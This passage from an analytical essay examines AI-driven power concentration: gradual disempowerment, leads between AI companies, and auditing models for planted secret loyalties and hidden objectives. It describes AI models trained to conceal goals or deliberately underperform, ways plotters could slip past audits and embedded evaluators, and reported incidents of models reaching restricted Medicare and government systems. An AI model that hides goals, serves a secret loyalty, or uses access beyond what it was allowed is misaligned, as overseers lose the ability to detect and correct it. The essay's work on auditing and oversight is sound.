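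Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil provides roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because 30% isn't enough to do much damage. Its example fits both explanations, and the difference between them matters a great deal if, as Hadshar expects, nearly all revenue eventually comes from AI.

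The token-tax proposal calls for governments to pass a tax on AI use while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also make governments depend on AI companies for money, which is the second step in the chain. Tom Davidson suggests a partial remedy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year.

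### Elections that decide very little

Hadshar expects both slow changes like these and deliberate power grabs to matter. But in her version of gradual change, a few people still end up in charge. She imagines an America that still holds elections, in which small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else believes.

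Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* also gives a version with dates. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The government puts all American AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, but the council's economic models predict that this would lead to collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of them from the merging companies, and are told that the merger is good for the country, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives could seize the council but don't need to, because "thousands of subtle nudges" already get them the decisions they want.

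In the version Kulveit and his co-authors describe, there may be no such executives. Ministers and company heads still sign the documents, but they approve whatever the AIs recommend, because anyone who refused would fall behind. The two versions differ in what would happen if the twenty most powerful people in the world agreed to change course. In Hadshar's version they could do it, so replacing them or limiting their power would help, but in the other version they couldn't.

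Hadshar doesn't think it matters much whether humans or AIs end up with the power. She says she excluded rule by AIs mainly to keep the problem manageable. The difference matters to anyone looking for a remedy, though it would mean little to a citizen with no say in government.

### A story without a culprit

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, and Kastner's depends on one man's decision to retrain his company's AI. Gradual disempowerment would have no such turning points. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as local decisions to delegate, many of them rational, that accumulate and compound. For example, a tax office might let an AI choose whom to audit, a court might let one summarise the evidence, and a ministry might stop hiring graduates. Each decision might save money and appear in a public report, so a whistleblower would have nothing to leak,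 and it would be impossible to identify the year in which people lost control.

The people living through it would have trouble noticing it too. Governments often attend to visible but minor problems and neglect serious ones that are less visible, a pattern called "policy myopia". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls this pattern the main way gradual disempowerment would happen, and rejects the standard account of it as misplaced attention. Every time officials let a system bypass them, they lose some of their ability to judge its decisions, until they no longer have the expertise to challenge it.

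Hadshar's dated scenario shows how hard it is to write about a gradual loss of control without a villain. It has an intelligence explosion, an ambitious company and AIs that secretly favour their makers, so it resembles Kastner's scenario. Her spoken version, with no named company or dates, is closer to the gradual process but less gripping.

People may overlook gradual disempowerment because it lacks drama, but its lack of drama isn't evidence that it will happen. Many unlikely social changes would also make dull stories.

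### What a useful scenario would measure

A scenario without a decisive event needs another way to show that people are losing control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measuring how much people use AI doesn't separate uses that give them more power from uses that take it away. Someone who lets an AI write all their code, for example, may just be getting more done. The post suggests checking whether people can still predict what a system will do, and whether its human overseers notice errors planted to test them.

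Suppose an inspector slips 20 bad recommendations into a benefits office's files each year. Staff stop 18 of them in the first year, 11 in the third and 2 in the sixth. By then human approval provides almost no check, though the office's procedures haven't changed. The inspector should count the errors staff correct rather than just those they notice, because overseers may notice a problem and still do nothing for fear of liability, as a commenter on the post noted.

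A scenario also has to distinguish dependence from permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, the benefits office is in trouble but recoverable if the agency can retrain its staff or replace the system. A writer could follow a few indicators of this kind, with thresholds that are only rough guesses:

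| Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of government revenue from AI companies | It rises well above the 30% or so that Norway gets from oil |
| Planted errors that officials correct | Fewer than half |
| Time a ministry would need to replace its AI supplier | Longer than one term of office |
| Popular laws that AI companies oppose | None has passed for several years |

The most useful date in such a story would be the last day an ordinary election could have reversed the process. Readers could then ask what voters should have done before that day, even if the characters don't recognise it.

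The story also has to account for people who would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In their account, every feedback makes matters worse, but real people form movements, and trends sometimes reverse. A plan has to meet much the same requirement under scenario scrutiny. If a politician could win by promising to take power back from the AI companies, the writer has to explain why nobody does.

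### Whether owners and voters would step in

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people, who could have AIs invest on their behalf. Even if AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to humans.

Kulveit replied that property is only secure if the state enforces the owner's rights, and that people can receive an income in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that the history of kings losing power looks more like a series of revolutions than a slow process nobody noticed. Charles I was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way more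 peacefully with such examples in mind.

Davidson also asked why the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments would let competition disempower them too, if they had truthful superintelligent advisers. Kulveit answered that the person in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it, and that a government's AIs would serve the institution. Davidson then asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AIs' goals. That question is hard to answer, which makes Hadshar's version more convincing than one with no human in charge. Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration.

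Ordinary voters are in a weaker position than those few dozen people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Hadshar agrees that Americans would probably keep the vote, but she isn't sure they would use it to prevent their disempowerment. They might care more about a war, the size of their payments or whether AIs deserve rights. People without jobs can't strike, and wealthy people might mistake a permanent loss of power for ordinary lobbying, or be making too much money to object.

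Hadshar's interviewer pointed out that retired people don't work either, yet democracies still look after them. That is fair, but pensioners share the vote with workers whom the state still needs. Davidson adds that if the problem develops slowly, people will have time to respond once they understand it better. Hadshar thinks manual work could become more valuable before AI learns to do it, which may even give people more leverage at first. But waiting is safe only if somebody watches the indicators during those years.

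### An adviser for everyone

Duvenaud calls AI that is truly on people's side the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn them which policies would take away their influence. But he says this might not be enough, because people can all see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AIs that are good at organising anti-government protests, and leave the public with "hobbled civilian versions".

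In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit adds that companies and states would have AI advisers too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are human and can be outwitted. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to the best one a company can buy. A company's AIs can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs serve people who want different things. One commenter replied that personal AIs with similar values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do.

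Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Kulveit's group tried to study the question by having AIs of different abilities bargain with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Kulveit thinks personal advisers would help slightly, but he doesn't expect them to be enough without a state that protects its citizens' power.

Davidson, arguing against his own view, suggested another way the advisers could fail. People might prefer AIs that flatter them and their political side, so companies would stop offering ones that tell them unwelcome truths. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that honesty would hurt sales that much, since company employees would want truthful AI for themselves.

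### Where gradual loss meets a coup

A gradual loss of control could also make a sudden one easier. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people slowly lose influence until much of the army is automated and they have little connection to the state, and then something like a coup follows. Jedlička expects upheaval even earlier, because fear of advanced AI can cause a crisis before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Such unrest might force governments to restrain AI, or give a president an excuse for emergency powers.

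Hadshar therefore favours measures that help against both dangers, such as making AI companies more transparent and giving people better tools for understanding events. An audit for secret loyalties might expose a plot to use the army's AIs, but it wouldn't help citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes.

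## Could one group get far enough ahead without being noticed?

In most scenarios where a company takes power, its AI has to be far better than anyone else's, and the people who could stop the plot have to find out too late. Getting that far ahead makes secrecy harder, because a company usually does it by buying chips and hiring researchers, and people notice that. A gradual loss of control doesn't require anyone to be ahead or to keep it secret.

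### Why leads have usually been modest

Tegmark's Omega Team had no close rival. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected that technology has mostly improved gradually, and that teams have usually had "only modest leads on other teams". If progress comes from thousands of small improvements spread across many firms, a team that finds one of them gets slightly ahead until the others copy it or find something better. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, a small team would need a single discovery worth more than everyone else's combined.

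Hanson thinks Tegmark assumes the discovery of a simple design that makes a computer better at thinking in general, so that it can then pick up any particular skill with little data or hardware. He points out that people don't learn like this. Students mostly learn specific skills, and struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The closest precedent he could find was our ancestors' ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and they needed roughly a million years to take over the world.

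He was partly wrong about learning. Companies now train a model on a huge amount of general text and then adapt it fairly quickly to particular jobs. But training takes enormous computing power, and several companies learned to do it at about the same time. His main objection has therefore held up well so far.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra agrees that the leading companies are close, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But she argues that the same few months will mean a much larger gap in ability once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

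If ability doubles every *D* months, a company that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the ability of its rival. For a three-month lead:

- If ability doubles once a year, the leader is 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19 times as able, or 19% ahead.
- If ability doubles every month, the leader is 2³ = 8 times as able.

The larger gap takes time to open, and it can close again. Suppose the ability of a company's AI doubles every year until it reaches some threshold, then every month for six months, then stops at a limit. The rival's AI goes through the same stages three months later.

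| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 2 times |
| 9 | 64 | 64 | None |

In this example, the leader is at least twice as able as its rival for about seven months, and eight times as able for three of them. A plotter would have to act in that period or hold the rival back. The numbers are invented, and real ability has no single scale, so being "eight times as able" may not be enough to defeat a government. The rival might also catch up sooner by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff. But a leader that kept its AI to itself could use it to stay ahead for longer.

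Hanson had already granted that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow, but said this doesn't help much in judging whether any team will find one. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would become a vast one, but says this depends heavily on how fast AI improves at that stage. The two mostly agree about the past but disagree about whether AI research will follow the same pattern.

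Keeping several companies level would avoid the problem, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to work on alignment.

### How far apart the companies are now

The best-documented gap is between the leading companies' models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time between then and 3 December.

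Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be more accurate.

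The leading companies' released models are very close in capability. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This looks much more like Hanson's scenario than Tegmark's.

But these are all public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a plotter needs a private lead. Three companies could look level in public while one was six months ahead internally. The case against a large lead therefore depends partly on how well companies can keep secrets.

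Computing power is less evenly spread, at least between countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

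A Chinese company can therefore be three months behind on test scores but much further behind on the computing power it would need for an intelligence explosion. Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies of an AI researcher for every one that Horinger could run. This gap is little evidence about whether one American company could get ahead of another, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have a great deal of computing power.

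### Whether AI research is speeding up enough

Cotra's argument depends on AI making AI research much faster. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on one part of that work, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. They set eight research problems and gave each attempt 40 hours on one H100 chip. The model being tested decided which experiments to run, and the same separate AI wrote the code every time. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

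Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it could typically match their 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

These figures allow a rough check of Cotra's argument. At the older pace, a company with a three-month lead would get about 16% more out of its experiments than its rival. At the newer pace, it would get twice as much as its rival, as if its chips were twice as fast. The leader has this advantage only if it keeps its best model to itself, because otherwise the rival can pay to use it.

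The same study also contains evidence that progress could be slower. AI is reaching good results sooner, but the quality of its final results isn't improving any faster than before. Compared with the experts' results, and regardless of how much computing the models used, that quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research. The study doesn't measure how much of a laboratory's work AI does, because choosing experiments is only part of research.

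Jaffe and Sherburn also put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes a trend less than a year old will continue.

In a November 2026 debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If progress is that slow, a three-month lead will stay modest for years and rivals will have plenty of time to copy whatever works. But a 20% chance within about two years is still high enough to justify preparing for a large lead.

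### What a satellite can see

A plotter would have to hide some combination of the computing power, how capable the newest model is, and whom it obeys. The computing power is the hardest to hide. Cottier and Bye based their figures on satellite images and public documents. They used the cooling equipment on each building's roof to estimate how much electricity the building could use, and ruled out one zone of the campus because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. In other images, moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that buildings were in use.

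The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but it is good enough to make it hard to believe that the Omega Team could secretly own the world's best hardware. However, a picture of a building's roof can't show whether the AI inside is answering customers or designing its own successor.

### Looking for a planted goal

Somebody has to examine a model to find out whom it obeys. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of examination in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal.

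Three of the four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but a later result also suggests that it did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

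*AuditBench* repeats this kind of experiment on a larger scale, with 56 models and an AI investigator in place of the human teams. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't readily reveal. One is a secret loyalty, where the model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigator questions a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right.

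The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool. The average across all the tools was 51% for the type of model that was easiest to audit and 22% for the hardest. If three audits each had a 58% chance of success, at least one would succeed 93% of the time if their failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a model that one investigator fails to catch is likely to be difficult for the next. Using different tools helps more than repeating the same audit. In one case, a better tool raised an investigator's success rate from 1 of 16 runs to 15 of 16.

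The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The investigator knew there was something to find, which a real auditor wouldn't, and it was allowed ten guesses, all of which would be false accusations if the company were honest. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop less directly. But the investigator was a fairly small model working to a short limit, and experts with more time might do much better.

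More worryingly, in some runs the investigator's tools gave it summaries that described the hidden behaviour directly, but it misread them. In others, it never used a tool that could have helped.

In these experiments, the people who planted the secret wanted to know whether auditors could find it. A company head protecting a real secret loyalty would have some control over who audits the model and how much they see. So the results show that detection is possible with good access, but not that auditors would get that access.

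### Months to notice an accident

Companies were slow in 2026 to discover or report what their own AI agents had done, even though nobody was known to be plotting anything. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model reached individual records. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about the delay.

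Anthropic took longer to discover one of its own cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the testing organisation METR, it found a set that the search had missed, containing the fourth incident, which dated from January.

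Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases, including some on American government websites. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

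These delays are long compared with the lead in the worked example. In the 84 days before OpenAI told the Australian agency, the leader's advantage would have grown from 1.2 times to about 7 times. In the roughly seven months before Anthropic found the January incident, the advantage would have peaked and begun to shrink. If companies can overlook an accident for that long, they may not quickly notice something a senior person is trying to hide.

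There are also reasons to be less pessimistic. A small accident in a mass of test records is easier to miss than a plan to take over a country, which must eventually affect many people. The records still existed, and sharing them with an outside organisation helped bring the January incident to light. The later search would have been impossible without automation. At one minute per transcript and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 4,000 years to read 481 million of them.

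But a company that relies on its AI to search the records must be able to trust that AI. In Kastner's story, the company's AIs are secretly loyal to its head, and they might be the ones doing the search.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI described its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work there within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

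Having evaluators at the company every day is a real improvement on auditing a finished model from outside. They can compare what the company says about its newest model with what staff are doing with it, which could reveal a private lead as well as a hidden goal. A company head also couldn't suddenly send the evaluators home without alarming everyone who knew about them.

Whether outside auditors would catch a plot depends on what their access covers. To find a secret loyalty, they would need to see how the company trains its next models and who can change the instructions. They would also need to know what its executives use the internal AI for. The agreed scope of an audit could leave out any of these without anyone intending harm. A publication delay of a few months could also last longer than the group's lead.

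Employees may notice a plot before outside evaluators do. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of giving it away in any month. If 100 people know, there is about a 63% chance that it comes out within a month. If only five know, there is about a 36% chance that it comes out within nine months. The 1% is a guess, but the difference between the two groups is large at any plausible rate. A company that replaces researchers with AI therefore has fewer potential whistleblowers, which makes outside evaluators more important.

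### When the government is in the way

A company head who wants to rule a country has to overcome its government, which has police, intelligence agencies and an army. If the government acts early enough, it doesn't need better AI than the company's. In the worked example, the leading AI is only about twice as able as its rival after a month, and officials who knew what was happening could still walk into the building and switch off the machines.

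Governments can act only on what they know, and in 2026 they learned about incidents largely from the companies. Anthropic chose to brief the White House, and OpenAI told Australia about the incident involving Australia's own portal. Governments are therefore a strong obstacle to a company only if they have their own way of finding out what is happening inside it.

Getting ahead and staying unnoticed are different problems for a head of government. He can create a lead by merging the AI companies, as the President does in *AI 2027*, even if their models were level beforehand. He can also classify the work, which could keep out the evaluators who now work at the companies. After the merger, the companies would no longer be rivals who could raise the alarm. The public might know about the project and approve of it, so he would only have to hide what he meant to do with it.

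The reader who raised government control with Cotra thought it much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and expected the government to also control the goals that companies train into their AIs. Close competition, satellite images and embedded evaluators are decent evidence that a company head would struggle to take power alone, but much weaker evidence that a president would struggle. This fits nonplus's estimate that most of the risk involves heads of government.

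The evidence on computing power also matters for another of nonplus's routes, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies. China's best models are only a few months behind America's, but its shortage of chips means it seems unlikely to get a decisive lead before 2030 unless American progress stalls or China acquires far more chips from elsewhere. Within the next few years, a democratic leader working with an American company seems the more plausible danger.

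### What would settle it

Somebody would have to compare the companies' private models to settle the question of the lead. Evaluators inside several companies could record when each company's best internal model first reached a given score, and publish the dates a few weeks later. If the companies stayed within three months of each other as AI took over more of their research, Hanson would look right if the difference in ability between them stayed about the same, and Cotra would look right if it kept doubling.

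Results like those in *TasteVal* could give an earlier warning. If the quality of AI's final results also began to double every three months, a short lead would soon become a large advantage. If it kept doubling about every 14 months, even on problems that take weeks to check, we would have much less reason to expect one company to get far ahead. If several companies combined their computing power, this assessment would change immediately, whatever the tests showed.

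The obvious way to test whether a secret loyalty would stay hidden is to run a larger version of the experiment by Marks and colleagues. A company could plant a harmless secret loyalty in some copies of its best model and leave others unaltered. It would then measure how often its own staff and the embedded evaluators found the loyalty, how long they took and how many unaltered copies they wrongly flagged. The evaluators should have only the access they have in their normal work. If they usually found the loyalty within weeks and rarely raised a false alarm, Kastner's plot would look much harder to carry out. A clean audit of a real model would be very weak evidence that it had no secret loyalty if they usually missed the planted one.

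Companies could also publish when they discovered each serious incident and when they told the people affected. If the delays before discovery and disclosure both fell from months to days, a company head would have much less time to act unnoticed. If the concern is a head of government, it would be more useful to check whether the evaluators kept their access, and their right to report to the legislature, after the government took over a project.

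## Do vivid scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

Few officials will read an audit of an AI model, but many have read or watched a story about AI taking over. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining an event changes how likely people think it is. Their experiments used elections, floods and football seasons, so applying the findings to AI requires some extrapolation.

### Why detail makes an event seem likelier

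In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

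The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These can't both be right, because any year that included both events would also include the suspension. The forecasters made a similar mistake about oil. They put the chance of a 30% fall in American consumption at 0.22%, but the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

They had broken the conjunction rule:

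P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them does. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them could have noticed the contradiction.

Another of their experiments is closer to stories about plotters. Students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what a police investigation might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the option added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it rules out every other reason for the killing, but it makes the killing easier to believe. Kastner also gives his company head a believable motive.

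Some psychologists doubt that these answers show faulty reasoning, because people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the beginning, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% still bet on the longer sequence.

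The wording of the question matters, though. When the researchers asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% in a group that also estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that asking about frequencies makes many such biases disappear. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings. Someone reading a scenario can use both sides' advice, because the error is common and counting cases makes it less common.

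The Istanbul result also has a more charitable explanation. Forecasters who read about Poland may have noticed a way for relations to collapse that they would otherwise have missed. If so, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the other group's was too low because they had failed to imagine a possibility that a good scenario could have shown them.

### The rule applied to Kastner's company head

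The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a company head becoming dictator at 2% to 20%. Kastner's plot is only one way that could happen, and it adds many details, so it must be less likely than whatever figure a reader accepts for the outcome in general.

Counting futures makes this easier to see. Take 1,000 futures without an AI takeover, and suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- in 50 of them, a company head becomes dictator
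- in 20 of those 50, he does it with AIs that are secretly loyal to him
- in 8 of those 20, the government first merges the rival companies into his
- in 2 of those 8, he rules from behind an elected president

The outcome then has a 5% chance, and Kastner's plot has a 0.2% chance. A reader who has just finished the story may feel that the plot is more likely than the outcome, since each event leads naturally to the next. The company head would very likely end up in charge if superhuman AIs secretly obeyed him, but this conditional probability doesn't show how likely he is to get those AIs. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people often start from a high conditional probability like this one and don't reduce it enough.

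They also warned that scenarios make an outcome reached through one chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. A plot could be exposed in many such ways. An engineer might talk, a deleted log might survive on a backup, or a rival might notice something odd in the AI's answers. Each would make an unconvincing scene, but the chance that at least one happens could be higher than the chance that the plot succeeds.

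Critics can misuse the rule too. According to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, Gary Marcus gave each of eight conditions for *AI 2027* a 5% chance and got 0.0000000039% for the whole scenario. Even if the conditions are independent, which is doubtful, that is only the chance of the story unfolding as described. In the example above, proving Kastner's exact plot impossible would rule out only 2 of the 50 futures in which a company head becomes dictator.

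The AI Futures Project itself describes some of the others. For example, the loyalty needn't be secret. A company head could leave the AI's written rules unclear about who has the final say, and the employees who noticed might be loyal to him or feel unable to object. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would then find none. A government that had prepared only for Kastner's version might be reassured by the clean audit.

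### Imagining an outcome

A story can also make its outcome seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

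In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who had imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined result were no more affected than those who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to picture. The evidence is modest, because both groups of students were small and the predicted win-loss record didn't improve, but other experiments support the same conclusion.

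Derek Koehler reviewed many studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He thought this was because they temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know, and meanwhile stop looking for alternatives and interpret the evidence differently. Reading *AI 2027* involves much the same process, because readers have to accept for a while that the intelligence explosion has begun in order to follow the plot. Psychologists have found that the effect usually weakens when people also have to explain a different outcome, which is a good reason to write two endings that start from the same situation.

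Later research mostly concerns events in people's own lives. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) link people's belief that an imagined event will occur with how vivid and familiar it is, how easily it comes to mind and how well it fits what they know about their own lives. In *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, people became more confident that events had happened to them after imagining those events. The effect could be smaller for takeover stories, because hardly anyone has personal experience of a coup by a company head, or larger, because readers have little besides the story to judge by.

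Experiments on storytelling are a closer match to published scenarios. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a 2010 study in which Karyn Riddle assigned students to watch television programmes that varied in how violent and vivid they were. Those who saw the most vivid violence most often gave significantly higher estimates of crime and of immoral behaviour by the police. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments on persuasion by stories. The correlation between reading or watching a story and holding the beliefs it favoured was about 0.17, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in those beliefs. One story is therefore unlikely to change most readers' opinions greatly, though a small average effect can matter if millions of people read it.

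### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Imagining several outcomes can still distort judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of different futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. The possibilities covered every case and didn't overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts worked through detailed scenarios for the separate possibilities, their totals came to more than one.

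Each story had made its own ending seem more likely, and the experts hadn't lowered their estimates for the other endings enough to compensate. The problem was worse among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were usually better forecasters, but the openness that helped them elsewhere seems to have made them rate every scenario too likely.

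A reader of the accounts of AI and power could easily do the same. Suppose someone reads a story about each outcome and puts the chance of a coup by a company head at 15%, a coup by a president at 15%, a dictatorship winning the AI race at 10%, an AI takeover at 20% and gradual disempowerment at 25%. If the same reader puts the chance that none of these happens at 40%, the total is 125%. Dividing every figure by 1.25 brings the total back to 100% and lowers the chance of avoiding all five outcomes from 40% to 32%.

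That repair assumes that reading inflated every figure in the same proportion, which is unlikely. Few people write gripping stories about a future in which AI companies keep competing, courts work and nobody takes over, so the 40% is probably the figure least inflated by stories. It may be better to leave it alone and reduce the other five from a combined 85% to 60%. Both corrections bring the total to 100%, so the reader still has to judge which figures to change.

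### Explaining a failure that hasn't happened

Imagining that an event has already happened can also be useful. *The premortem*, by Collins, describes a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who thought about it as a possibility. The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were.

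The psychologist Gary Klein cited this result in 2007 to support the "premortem", but he described it as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. That is a much bigger claim, because someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones.

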